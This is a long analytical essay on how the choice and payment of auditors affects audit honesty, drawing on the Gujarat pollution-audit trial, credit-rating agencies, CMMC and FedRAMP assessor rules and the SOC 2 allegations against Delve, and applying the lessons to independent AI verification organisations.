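In the control group, auditors consistently understated pollution. For suspended particulate matter, the fine particles and droplets in boiler smoke, auditors reported 93% of plants within the legal limit, but back-checkers found 59% over it. Auditors also placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where back-checkers found only 19%. An auditor inventing a reading would have reason to choose one in this range, because the plant would pass and the number would not stand out.

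Across all pollutants, about 29% of the control group's audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some auditors probably still made up readings, because 39% of the particulate readings in the new system fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-check readings.

The plants' average emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, gives this as 28% in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimate for air was too small to distinguish from zero. The overall figure also depends heavily on a few control plants with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it, though Duflo and colleagues argue that the readings are genuine because those plants had long records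 of violations.

The dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits how the board punished violations. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. It did so in under 10% of cases when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. Honest AI verification would presumably have the same weakness if no regulator, insurer or customer acted on a bad report.

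### Which part of the package worked

The trial tested the four changes as a single package because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. Any of them could have contributed. Random assignment stops a plant from replacing a strict auditor, and a fixed fee above the cost of the work removes the need to skimp on it. The higher fee also gives auditors more to lose if the board strikes them off. Back-checks make a false report riskier, and the bonus rewards accuracy directly.

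Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firms reported higher pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement can't simply come from better auditors joining the new system. (Measured against the back-checks, the difference within firms pointed the same way but was not statistically significant.)

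There is weaker evidence on two of the parts, the bonuses and the back-checks. Reported pollution in the new system fell gradually over the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, just as the bonuses began. But every auditor in the new system got the bonus scheme at the same time, so attributing the jump to the bonuses assumes that nothing else changed then. Auditors also became more accurate at control plants after a recent back-check on one of their clients, which suggests that the back-checks had some effect by themselves.

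The researchers think each part depends on the others. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee or hand part of it back to the plant. With back-checks alone, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, because plants would still hire them. Random assignment would achieve little if the price stayed below the cost of an honest audit. This reasoning is persuasive, but the trial could not test it.

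Gujarat has since adopted only part of the package. The board approved the reforms in 2012 and introduced them in 2015, after the High Court consented. Software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed fee. But as of 2019 the board had not started on-site back-checks, and its own officials reviewed the reports. 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain this.

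The Comptroller and Auditor General, India's national auditor, later concluded that the High Court's orders were "not being followed prudently". In every case it checked, the auditors had measured noise only during the day, and the board had not raised this with them. A random draw gives careless and careful auditors the same chance of work, so auditors gain little from being careful if nobody repeats their measurements.

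### What the trial does not test

The trial changed who chose and paid the auditors, but not their other work. Auditors in both groups gave plants recommendations on pollution control, so the trial could not compare auditors who gave advice with auditors who did not. Auditors also did not decide which plants or pollutants to list. The results therefore provide no direct evidence for barring a firm from verifying an AI inventory it compiled or controls it advised on.

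They are relevant to the conflict that would remain under such a bar, because the hospital group would still choose and pay its verifier.

Central assignment has the opposite gap, because a random draw could pick the firm that made the inventory. The national Environment Audit Rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) are meant to address both problems. They call for random assignment, and they bar auditors from checking their own work or auditing anyone for whom they prepared an environmental impact assessment. But they also list audits assigned by the project's owner among an auditor's duties, and they leave fees to later guidelines. It is unclear how often owners will still choose their auditor.

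The trial also provides little evidence about the unconscious bias that appeared in the role-play experiments. When auditors sell reports for less than the measurements cost, most false readings are probably deliberate, and money and inspections can deter deliberate falsification.

The new system also didn't reach plants that filed no audit. Roughly 30% of plants filed none each year, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers suspect that the dirtiest plants in the control group were especially likely not to file. Better auditors can't help at plants they are never sent to, and the same is true of AI systems missing from an inventory.

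### The credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before 2008, with much more at stake. Banks bundled loans, many of them risky mortgages, into securities and paid an agency to rate them. If the agency would not award AAA, the top grade, the bank could go to another. The US government officially recognized the agencies, and investors relied on their grades until the housing market fell.

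Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest the fee is part of the problem. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within a single credit rating agency, the internal surveillance team judged bundled debt more accurately than the team that dealt with customers. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

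In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to collect fees upfront. That makes it harder for a bank to withhold payment over a disappointing rating, but the bank still chooses the agency.

### A pooled fund for AI verification

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose a way to avoid a repeat of this in AI. US state laws and bills use the term "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) for bodies officially recognised as fit to assess AI systems. At present, the leading AI companies choose their own evaluators and often pay them, as Anthropic does with the consultancy Accenture. Under the proposal, companies would still pay for the evaluations but would no longer choose who carries them out.

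A law would compel companies to pay into a fund in advance, on a sliding scale. The companies that build the most advanced AI would pay first, and organisations that use AI, such as the hospital group, would join as the market grew. The closest models are the fees that support the PCAOB and those that drug makers pay towards government review of their products. An administrator would run the fund, and neither the companies nor the verifiers would have a say in governing it. The Gujarat researchers raised the money for their pool themselves, so the trial offers no evidence on how hard it is to make companies pay.

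The administrator would assign verifiers through a committee. Verifiers would bid by submitting an evaluation plan, and the committee would check each bid for technical quality, security, expertise and staffing before comparing costs. If several verifiers qualified, the work could rotate among them or go to the best bid. Results of earlier quality reviews would also count.

A company could challenge the choice of verifier only by documenting a conflict of interest or a gap in the verifier's qualifications. It could also object to a request for information if it proposed an alternative, and an outside arbitrator would decide. If the evidence never arrived, the verifier could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding documents.

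Verifiers would be paid at agreed milestones, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. Part of the fund would pay for repeat evaluations, which neither the company nor the original verifier could veto. These repeats are the nearest equivalent to Gujarat's back-checks. Kalkar and colleagues also say that verifiers should not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, so their plan deals with both kinds of conflict.

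Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes another pooled fund. An independent nonprofit would run it, partly because competitors who pool their money can run into antitrust problems. Companies would not pick their own assessors, but the plan would take more input from industry, including on who qualifies as an assessor.

### Would verifiers still compete on speed and cost?

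The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, objects to a different scheme, in which the government licenses competing IVOs and AI developers opt in for some protection from lawsuits. He expects the IVOs to enforce the government's bare minimum and compete on speed and price, because that is what their clients want. He doubts that customers would punish this, since some may take light checks as a sign that the developer is concentrating on features. The threat of losing a licence did not keep the rating agencies honest either.

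Pooled payment solves much of this problem, because a verifier gains no extra work by being quick and lenient if the developer cannot choose it. The fund could still come under pressure to keep fees low, though. Companies would lobby for low fees, and a committee with a small budget might treat the lowest adequate bid as the best one. If the fee fell below the cost of doing the work, verifiers would have the same reason to cut corners as Gujarat's auditors did under the old system.

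Scholl also argues that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to make IVOs improve their methods. This seems too strong, because assigned auditors in Gujarat still competed for a bonus. A fund could likewise give more work to verifiers whose results hold up when somebody repeats them.

That depends on being able to tell whose results are accurate. In Gujarat, a second team could take the same measurement at the same outlet ten days later. A second team could check some AI verification work in a similar way, by rerunning the hospital group's scan-reading software on the same images or searching supplier payments for systems missing from the inventory. But no quick second measurement can show whether an advanced model might help somebody cause a catastrophe. Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluation methods are immature and that many of the institutions their plan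 needs do not exist yet. For questions about catastrophic risk, Scholl's worry mostly still applies, because a careless verifier could go undetected for years.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the gross cost of their reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. Switching auditors also adds to the cost, because each new auditor has to learn the client, and AI systems take far longer to understand than a wastewater pipe. The researchers suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time where learning the client's books is expensive. Longer assignments would give an AI verifier time to learn the systems but also time to grow close to the client.

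Finally, a pool works only if companies cannot leave it. If joining were voluntary, a developer that disliked its assigned verifier could drop out, and the fund would have to please the companies that pay into it. The proposal therefore relies on legislation. Even that may not be enough, since Gujarat's plants risked being closed and having their water and electricity cut off if they failed to file an audit, and many still did not file.

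## Cybersecurity assessors for the US government: barring the adviser

The Gujarat trial changed who chose and paid the verifier, and left auditors free to give advice. In two US cybersecurity programmes, companies choose and pay their own assessors, but a firm that has advised a company must wait two or three years before assessing what it advised on.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers companies that work for the Pentagon. Its middle tier, Level 2, sets 110 security requirements for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings. Depending on the contract, a company either assesses itself or hires an outside firm every three years. The Cyber AB, a nonprofit under contract to the Pentagon, licenses those firms, called CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations.

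FedRAMP does a similar job for the cloud services that federal agencies use. A2LA, a nonprofit that accredits laboratories and inspection bodies, vets the assessors, and FedRAMP then decides whether to recognise them. The cloud provider hires the assessor, an arrangement that "reduces cost for taxpayers", according to FedRAMP's *Independent Assessment Services*.

In both programmes, preparing clients for assessment is a separate business. The Cyber AB's letter to the Pentagon, *Response to the DoW's "Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden (RFI)"* (2026), describes how the Cyber AB hired an outside company to run much of its security and paid for a mock assessment when it had to meet Level 2 itself. According to the letter, there are over 2,000 registered practitioners, who help contractors prepare, and over 110 assessor firms. Infosec Institute's *C3PAO certification guide* explains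 that some firms do both jobs, but for different clients.

### Whom the rules bar, and for how long

The Pentagon's CMMC regulation requires the Cyber AB to have a code of conduct that keeps "CMMC Ecosystem members" out of a Level 2 certification assessment if they "served as a consultant to prepare the organization for any CMMC assessment" within the past three years (online Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 170.8 Accreditation Body*).

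The sentence doesn't make clear whether a "member" is a person or a firm. The same section applies the conduct policies to "individuals, entities, and groups" that provide assessments, so the better reading is that the word covers both. *Why a CMMC Assessor Cannot Offer Consultation Services to the Same Company*, a guide for contractors from the company Smithers, reads it that way too. If the bar applied only to people, a firm could advise a contractor with one team and certify it with another.

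A bigger gap is that the section doesn't mention affiliates such as parents, subsidiaries or sister companies, all of which the SEC counts as part of an accounting firm. It does require members to avoid anything that could create an "actual or perceived conflict of interest", which would plausibly cover a sister company. But applying that rule takes judgement, while applying the three-year bar only requires checking a date.

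Assessors may affiliate with as many assessor firms as they like, according to an FAQ from The Cyber AB. Suppose an assessor works part of the week for a firm that advised a contractor and part for an unrelated firm, which puts her on the team assessing that contractor. The three-year bar doesn't apply, because neither she nor the unrelated firm advised the contractor. Only the general duty to avoid and disclose conflicts covers her tie to the firm that did. Advisers and assessors also often have the same training. The eCFR section on certified professionals describes a credential that trains people to advise clients and also lets them join assessment teams.

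Members must disclose any actual or potential conflict to the Cyber AB's leadership in writing, as soon as they know of it or reasonably should. Under the assessment procedure, firms identify and handle conflicts before they sign a contract, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Updates Coming to the CMMC Level 2 Procedural Guide in December* (2025). Etactics, a compliance vendor, lists a form in which the firm and its team members attest that they have not given the client consulting, advisory or implementation support. Under eCFR's *§ 170.9 CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)*, firms must also record which organisations they consulted for and keep those records for six years, which should be three years longer than the bar lasts.

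The Cyber AB investigates suspected violations. It has 72 hours to tell the Pentagon about a new investigation and 15 business days to report the result. The Pentagon's CMMC office can review the Cyber AB's decisions and evaluate alleged conflicts, under eCFR's *Government Roles and Responsibilities*. A contractor that disputes its assessment result appeals first to the assessor firm and then to the Cyber AB, whose decision is final.

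Under FedRAMP's "advisory separation" rule, an assessor may not assess a cloud service within two years of supplying "advisory or consulting services for that offering", unless FedRAMP publishes an exception for a pilot or another limited process (FedRAMP, 2026). The rule applies to the recognised assessment service, meaning the firm, so the firm can't avoid it by assigning different staff. But it covers only the cloud service the firm advised on. A firm that spent 2025 preparing a company's payroll product for certification could assess the same company's email product in 2026, though the fees and the friendly relationship would be the same.

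When an assessor breaks the rules, FedRAMP can choose to call a meeting, demand a corrective plan or revoke recognition. A firm that loses recognition twice can't get it back. Assessors have to report a change in foreign ownership within 48 hours. The recognition rules don't similarly require them to report consulting work, though A2LA's own requirements may cover some of it.

### Advice during the assessment

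FedRAMP rewrote its rules in 2026, after a year of testing 20x, a new certification path that relies more on measurable, reusable evidence. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced the Consolidated Rules in June, when 20x stopped being a pilot. Some of the changes are only in terminology, such as granting a "certification" instead of an "authorization" and calling third-party assessment organizations "independent assessors" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, 2026).

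The two-year gap probably isn't new. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* describes the recognition requirements as nearly unchanged, except for a significant new rule that an assessor must complete at least two assessments every two years. FedRAMP (2026) explained in a February notice that some companies had been seeking recognition as assessors with no intention of assessing anybody. A few had admitted this while objecting to the proposal, explaining that they had paid for accreditation solely to sell advice. These companies were using accreditation to advertise their consulting, but it doesn't test whether a firm gives good advice, so clients were learning less from it than they thought.

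The rules did change on how much an assessor may help during the job. Under FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), assessors may suggest ways to improve a provider's security or its reporting, unless this is likely to compromise their objectivity. FedRAMP's example of going too far is telling a provider "if you implement it like this then you will pass". In its guidance to assessors, FedRAMP argues that "collaboration does not weaken independence", provided they keep enough distance to challenge the provider (FedRAMP).

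That seems too confident, because an assessor who suggests a better way to keep logs in 2026 may judge those logs at the 2027 annual assessment. The two-year bar can't be meant to treat suggestions made during an assessment as advisory work, because an assessor who made one could then never come back the following year.

CMMC restricts advice at a much earlier point. Even in a mock assessment, the assessor may tell the contractor only whether it met each requirement, not how to fix a failure, according to Elevate Consult, a consultancy. Contractors have to pay somebody else for that advice. The drawback is that the person who found the fault often knows the quickest fix.

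Two other FedRAMP changes support independence. Where FedRAMP itself makes the certification decision, assessors no longer give an overall recommendation, so they can't offer clients a favourable one. They also have to inspect the working system, including the code where appropriate, and can't rely on documents and screenshots. This reduces the influence of an adviser who has written impressive documents. On the older path, where an agency sponsors the service, the agency still usually relies on the assessor's recommendation.

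### Who draws the boundary

Neither programme has the verifier write the inventory. In FedRAMP, the provider must identify every resource likely to handle federal customer data or affect its security, and those resources make up the cloud service for certification purposes. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) describes the goal as a boundary narrow enough to avoid unnecessary review. The bar on advisers applies to "the same cloud service offering". Because the provider decides what the offering contains, splitting or merging products could make it unclear whether a former adviser is assessing the same one.

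In CMMC the contractor documents its assets in an inventory, a network diagram and a system security plan. eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) sorts these assets into categories that determine how closely the assessor examines them. A laptop that stores controlled drawings gets the full assessment. A laptop that could store them, but shouldn't under company policy, is a "contractor risk managed asset". If the security plan documents such assets well enough, the assessor doesn't test them against the other requirements and may make at most a limited check. Out-of-scope machines aren't tested. So whoever categorizes the assets, possibly an adviser paid by the contractor, has already decided much of what the assessor will examine.

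Before the assessment, the assessor firm reviews the security plan, and a pre-assessment form records which assets are in scope. These steps catch a plan that contradicts itself, or a diagram that shows a server the inventory lacks. They are less likely to catch a server missing from both the diagram and the inventory, which is the same problem as the hospital group's ten unlisted AI systems. Section 170.9 requires assessor firms to confine their work to the system within the agreed scope, and does not require them to search outside it.

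FedRAMP goes a little further by requiring assessors to check every applicable rule, including the one that tells providers to identify all relevant resources, so completeness is formally part of the assessment. The guidance encourages assessors to trace important claims back to reliable sources, but they choose the method.

Lists also go out of date. The Cyber AB warns, from its experience after passing an assessment itself, that new devices, cloud services or software can change the assessed boundary or open an unmonitored way in.

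### A firm that made the list in 2025

Suppose a company that machines missile parts hires a consultancy that is also a licensed assessor to list every device and account that handles controlled drawings. The consultancy delivers the list in May 2025. It asks to assess the company in September 2026, but another firm gets the job. It asks again in September 2029, when the three-year certificate runs out. Whether the rules allow each assessment depends on why the consultancy made the list and whether it kept working on the list afterward. The last two rows show the same dates for a firm that listed the resources in a cloud service.

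| What the firm did | September 2026 | September 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| CMMC: made the list in May 2025 to prepare for certification | No | Yes, since May 2028 |
| CMMC: made the list, then updated it every year until May 2027 | No | No, until May 2030 |
| CMMC: made the list for the company's insurer | Probably not | Probably |
| FedRAMP: listed the resources in one cloud service in May 2025 | No, until May 2027 | Yes |
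| FedRAMP: the same provider's other cloud service | Yes | Yes |

The insurer's list is the hardest case. The three-year bar covers consulting to prepare for a CMMC assessment, and this consulting had another purpose. But the firm would still have to disclose it, and it couldn't honestly sign the attestation that Etactics describes, which covers any advisory support. FedRAMP's similarly broad draft guidance bars a firm from assessing a provider it helped prepare (FedRAMP). Making the list of resources surely counts as preparation, even if the firm calls it a scan.

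A CMMC certificate also lasts three years, so a firm that advises a company once is barred from assessing it for one round of certification, while a firm that keeps advising it is barred from every round. The longer bar for continuing advisers seems right, because they have more fees at stake and more recent work to defend.

Elapsed time is still a poor measure of the self-review threat. By 2029 the parts maker will have replaced most of its laptops, but it may not have revisited the decision to leave an old file server in the warehouse out of scope. If the 2026 assessor accepted that boundary, the rules would let the consultancy check its own 2025 decision in 2029. A stricter rule would keep the bar in place for as long as the client relies on the firm's work. It would be harder to administer because somebody would have to compare the two lists, though the six-year records would help.

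### What regulators have caught

The most visible early conflict was within the accreditation body. Nextgov's *DOD's Cybersecurity Accreditation Partner Working to Address Conflict of Interest Issues* (2021) reported that its members owned consulting firms. The body also collected fees from both would-be assessors and the consultants it registered. The current regulation requires the body's staff and directors to disclose conflicts to the Pentagon and bars them from CMMC work for a year after they leave. The body must also show the Pentagon its plans for raising revenue. Another organisation, the Cyber EF, now administers the registered practitioners. The accreditation body, the Cyber AB, still enforces the code of conduct on the firms it licenses.

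In January 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General found problems in how assessor firms are licensed. Firms must meet 12 requirements before they can start work, but two of 11 authorised firms had no signed agreement and code of conduct on file, and the accreditation body had missed other checks. The code includes the consulting bar, so the two firms were assessing contractors with no record that they had promised to obey the bar.

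None of this involved a firm caught assessing its own consulting client. That is weak evidence that firms comply, because under § 170.8 the results of investigations go to the Pentagon and no one has to publish them. A contractor choosing an assessor can look up whether the firm has a licence, but may have no way to learn whether it has broken the rule.

### Whether anyone is left to hire

About 80,000 contractors need Level 2 certification, according to a March 2026 GAO report summarised in *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* (Smith, 2026). The Cyber AB had authorised 92 assessor firms by December 2025. The Pentagon had not documented what it would do if these firms couldn't keep up, according to *More CMMC Concerns Highlighted In The New GAO Report* (Gotthelf, 2026). By August there were over 110 firms and over 1,100 certified assessors, and about 2,000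 contractors held certificates.

If all 80,000 contractors needed a new assessment every three years, firms would have to do roughly 27,000 assessments a year, or about 240 each. Each assessment needs at least three certified assessors, two on the team and one to check quality. Every certified assessor in the country would have to work on about 73 assessments a year, more than one a week. Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) already described long waits in May.

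The consulting bar removes very few choices for any one contractor. A company that has taken advice from two licensed firms can still go to more than 100 others, whereas a multinational can run out of eligible auditors. The total number of assessments needn't fall either, because a firm that can't assess its own advisory client can assess somebody else's. The burden of an exclusion rule depends mainly on how few firms are qualified, and much less on how long the queue is.

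The bar can delay a contractor's assessment when the queue is long. If the contractor's adviser has a free slot in March and every other firm is booked until autumn, the contractor has to wait. Less visibly, advisory work also takes labour away from assessments, because skilled people who spend the year advising aren't assessing, and advice may pay better. But letting firms do both for the same client wouldn't increase the number of skilled people.

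When asked how to cut costs, the Cyber AB proposed dropping the government background check for assessors, which takes several months and has become a bottleneck. It also proposed letting one lead assessor do small jobs with one colleague checking quality, allowing partial reassessments when a contractor changes its network, and giving credit for certificates the contractor already holds. It did not ask the Pentagon to shorten the consulting bar, though the firms it licenses would benefit from that.

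For now, many contractors don't need an outside assessor. The Pentagon had planned to require outside Level 2 assessments for many contractors from 10 November 2026. On 13 July it paused that phase for a 60-day review focused on cost and complexity for smaller companies (Alspach, 2026, *CMMC*). It formalised the pause on 3 September. In October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the review's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme.

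Contractors seem to be hedging. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a summer survey in which 78% of respondents already had certification or were still working towards it, and 22% had delayed or slowed down. The survey came from Redspin, which has a stake in the results because its vice president is a lead CMMC assessor. Large contractors can also demand certificates from their suppliers whatever the Pentagon does, and only 11% of subcontractors had heard that their customers were pausing.

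During the pause, companies must still meet the 110 requirements, and self-assessments continue. The Cyber AB, which has an obvious interest in outside assessment, calls self-assessment a proven failure. Part of its evidence is its own case, which is more persuasive because it is embarrassing. Its internal review was less rigorous than the mock and official assessments that followed. It blames a conflict of interest, since IT staff who report a gap are reporting on their own performance. A company that would have had to wait three years before hiring its former adviser as its assessor can now assess itself.

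## Compliance software and SOC 2 reports

Under the rules for government cybersecurity assessors, the waiting period starts on the date the advice ends. Many private companies now get similar help from software they subscribe to all year. Dozens of vendors sell these compliance platforms, mostly to companies that want a SOC 2 report.

### Who writes a SOC 2 report

SOC (System and Organization Controls) reports date from 2011 and follow standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the main professional association for US accountants. A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion on the controls that protect customers' data at a service company, such as a cloud provider. Only a licensed accounting firm may issue one, as Wisnieski (2026) explains in *SOC 2 Isn’t A Software Feature, It’s An Independent Attestation*. No law requires a SOC 2 report, but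 many large businesses won't buy software from a supplier without one.

In a SOC 2 report, the company describes its system, including its products, suppliers and security measures, and signs a statement that the description is accurate. It also supplies the list of controls, often with an adviser's help. The auditor designs the tests, records a result for each control and writes the opinion. In a Type II report, the auditor tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. A Type I report covers only their design on one date.

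The company writes the description, so it largely decides what the opinion covers, as a Pentagon contractor does by writing its security plan. But the auditor also has to check the description.

### From connecting systems to choosing the auditor

A compliance platform can take a client through most of the process:

1. It connects to the client's cloud accounts and other systems.
2. It lists the client's staff, suppliers and devices.
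3. It collects evidence, such as security settings, and displays it on a dashboard.
4. It supplies draft policies, risk assessments and other documents for the client to edit.
5. It introduces an accounting firm and gives the firm access to the dashboard.

Most compliance software vendors are not accounting firms, so they need one to sign SOC 2 reports. *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026) describes vendors that have built networks of accounting firms, often small ones, to do this.

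Listing devices is a form of discovery, and drafting policies is advisory work. A vendor can do both without affecting the auditor's verdict if the auditor remains free to choose its tests and report what it finds. Problems arise from the terms between the vendor and the auditor, which *SOC engagements* examined in the AICPA's *Journal of Accountancy* in April 2026.

One such term is the audit fee, which some vendors set themselves when they sell the audit as part of a package. The AICPA's code requires the auditor to set it. An auditor may charge less because it knows the platform well, but it may not justify its fee by pointing to the vendor's other services. If a vendor pushes the fee below the cost of proper testing, the auditor has the same reason to skip tests that Gujarat's pollution auditors had.

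Referrals can make an auditor dependent on a vendor in a less visible way. An auditor that pays for referrals may have to disclose the payment to the referred clients in writing, but it can also depend on referrals it doesn't pay for. Suppose a small accounting firm issues 450 SOC 2 reports a year, all at the same price, and one platform introduced 400 of the clients. Each client provides about 0.2% of the firm's fees, far below the 10% or 15% at which regulators in other fields start to worry, but the clients introduced by the platform together provide almost 90%. The AICPA's guidance on platforms lists concentrated or exclusive referrals as a threat but sets no limit on them.

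Other terms affect the audit itself. A contract might set a fixed deadline, let the vendor sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client, or stop the auditor from criticising the vendor. Some terms make the auditor pay the vendor for access to evidence, so an auditor on a fixed fee would earn more by looking at less of it.

Common ownership can eliminate the separation between compliance software vendors and auditors. Some platforms have started their own audit firms, and some accounting firms are building platforms, according to Sensiba's *AICPA Emphasizes Auditor Independence in the SOC 2 Industry*. If the vendor and auditor belong to the same network, the AICPA expects the auditor to consider the vendor's interests and client relationships when judging its own independence. This is looser than the SEC's rule, which bans auditors from selling certain services to public audit clients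 and treats affiliates as one firm.

A vendor has the most influence if it writes the auditor's part of the report. Suggesting a list of controls is still advice, and suggesting a test steers the auditor, though a careful auditor can change the test. But if the vendor writes the result before anybody has run the test, the auditor only has to sign. Linford & Co's *AICPA FAQs on SOC 2 Automation Tools* explains that an accounting firm can't simply download a report from a platform and issue it. The firm has to validate the platform's data, sometimes by going back to the original system.

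### The accusations against Delve

Two MIT students founded Delve in 2023 and promised to use AI agents to get companies through compliance in days. Delve raised money at a $300 million valuation in July 2025. On 18 March 2026 an anonymous author published a long post accusing Delve of fraud, according to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal* in the business magazine Inc. The author claimed to work for a former Delve client.

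The post, by DeepDelver (2026) and titled *Delve*, relies heavily on several hundred draft audit reports that leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet in December 2025. It alleges that:

- Delve wrote the auditor's tests, results and opinion into drafts before clients had described their systems.
- 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained the same sentence about scanning devices.
- All 259 Type II reports gave identical reasons for not testing four controls, including that the client had no security incidents, no significant staff changes and no departing customers.
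- Delve gave clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened.
- Over 99% of clients in the previous six months had used one of two audit firms, which approved the reports without independent checks.

Somebody probably filled in the identical results from a template, since they are unlikely to be a coincidence. If each company had only a 5% chance of a significant staff change during its audit period, the chance that none of the 259 had one would be 0.95^259, or about one in 600,000. However, the files were drafts, and an auditor could have corrected them before signing. Establishing what the auditors tested would require their working papers.

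Delve denied issuing or faking reports in its *Response to Misleading Claims* on 20 March. The company said that licensed auditors independently tested the controls, and that customers could choose their own auditor or one from its network. It also said that reports naturally overlap because companies adopt standard sets of controls, and that its board minutes and policies were only templates for customers to edit.

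Two start-ups that use the same cloud provider may well need the same controls, but that doesn't explain why they would have the same results. Delve also acknowledged that its platform gave customers a draft report to edit, based on auditors' templates, but it did not address whether the drafts already contained results.

On 3 April the chief executive, Kaushik, apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* and said the company had fallen short of its own standard as it grew. Delve had removed some audit firms from its network, offered free repeat audits and halted any automation that interacted with audit workflows. But Kaushik said the posts mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context. He said the evidence pointed to an attacker who had bought Delve's service under false pretences and stolen its data, including the spreadsheet that tracked audits.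 If so, the spreadsheet is genuine, though the anonymous author may still have misread it.

In another statement, Delve promised to move its communications with auditors to channels customers could see, and offered customers formal engagement letters from their auditors. Both measures would help clients learn who is auditing them, which they should have been told from the start.

Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* reports that Y Combinator and Delve had parted ways. Among Delve's clients, Bland said it was hiring an independent auditor, 11x said it would change provider, and Lovable said it had already left in late 2025. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter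 Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* describes a proposed class action that accuses Mercor and its vendors, including Delve, of negligently failing to protect personal information. That suit doesn't test the claims about audit reports.

Sherry notes speculation that the anonymous author has ties to a competitor. The best outside support for the post comes from Wispr Flow, a named client, whose own review found gaps "between policy and implementation". This suggests some paperwork didn't match practice, but doesn't show who was at fault. The author says their own employer adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them.

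A client that wants a certificate quickly may be happy with a weak audit. The vendor wants to keep the client, and the auditor wants more referrals. Only the client's customers need an honest report, and they have no say in the contracts.

### How the accountants responded

The AICPA had raised concerns about compliance software before the Delve post, in an alert described in Grant Thornton's *What businesses need to know about SOC 2 developments*. The alert noted that companies other than accounting firms often market the tools. The AICPA can't discipline most of the vendors because they aren't accounting firms, but it can act against the accounting firms that sign the reports.

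The AICPA's main tool is peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm check a sample of its work. In May 2026 the AICPA told reviewers that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If deadlines look unreasonable or other warning signs appear, reviewers may compare several jobs, often about five, from different partners. Work that uses identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for every client fails to meet professional standards. The accounting firm may then have to change its quality controls or have an outside party review completed work.

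Comparing reports is a good response because it exposes a template that looks normal in any one report. But reviewers need at least two templated reports in their sample to see a match. If an accounting firm uses the template for half of its clients, five randomly chosen reports will include at least two templated ones about 81% of the time. If it uses the template for a fifth of them, the chance falls to about 26%. A vendor could also use a language model to word each report differently, so reviewers would have to check whether the tests fit the client.

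The ethics guidance leaves more to the auditor's judgement. It tells an auditor to identify threats, apply safeguards and decline the job if the safeguards don't work. An accounting firm that gets 90% of its work from one platform has an obvious reason to judge its own safeguards adequate.

Customers who receive a SOC 2 report are even worse placed than peer reviewers to spot problems. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises businesses to ask whether the findings make sense, since zero incidents across dozens or hundreds of organisations should invite scrutiny. But a SOC 2 report goes only to specified readers, so a customer who sees one supplier's clean report can't tell that 258 others are identical. In the Delve case, the reports were compared only after they leaked.

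### Evidence read directly from systems

The software itself can still improve an audit. A direct connection lets an auditor read a system's settings as they are, while screenshots show only what the client chose to capture, and when. Journal of Accountancy quotes critics of quick SOC 2 reports who accept that these connections save work and modernise the job.

Direct connections can also replace sampling. Suppose a company has 400 laptops and 20 of them are not encrypted. An auditor who checks 25 at random will miss all 20 about 27% of the time. A platform that reads the settings of all 400 will find all 20 unencrypted ones, and can repeat the check daily.

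These gains depend on the software actually connecting to the client's systems. DeepDelver alleges that most of Delve's integrations only stored screenshots that clients had taken by hand, while Delve says it supports more than 120 automated ones. A check of all 400 laptops also misses any that the client never connected.

Accurate readings from compliance software can still lead to a wrong conclusion. KPMG's *Beyond checkbox* warns that a platform may confirm that a control exists without addressing whether it is effective against the company's particular risks. For example, software can confirm that a hospital records every error its triage tool makes, even if nobody reads the records. An auditor needs to check the platform's readings against the original systems and then judge what they mean.

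### When the platform lists AI systems

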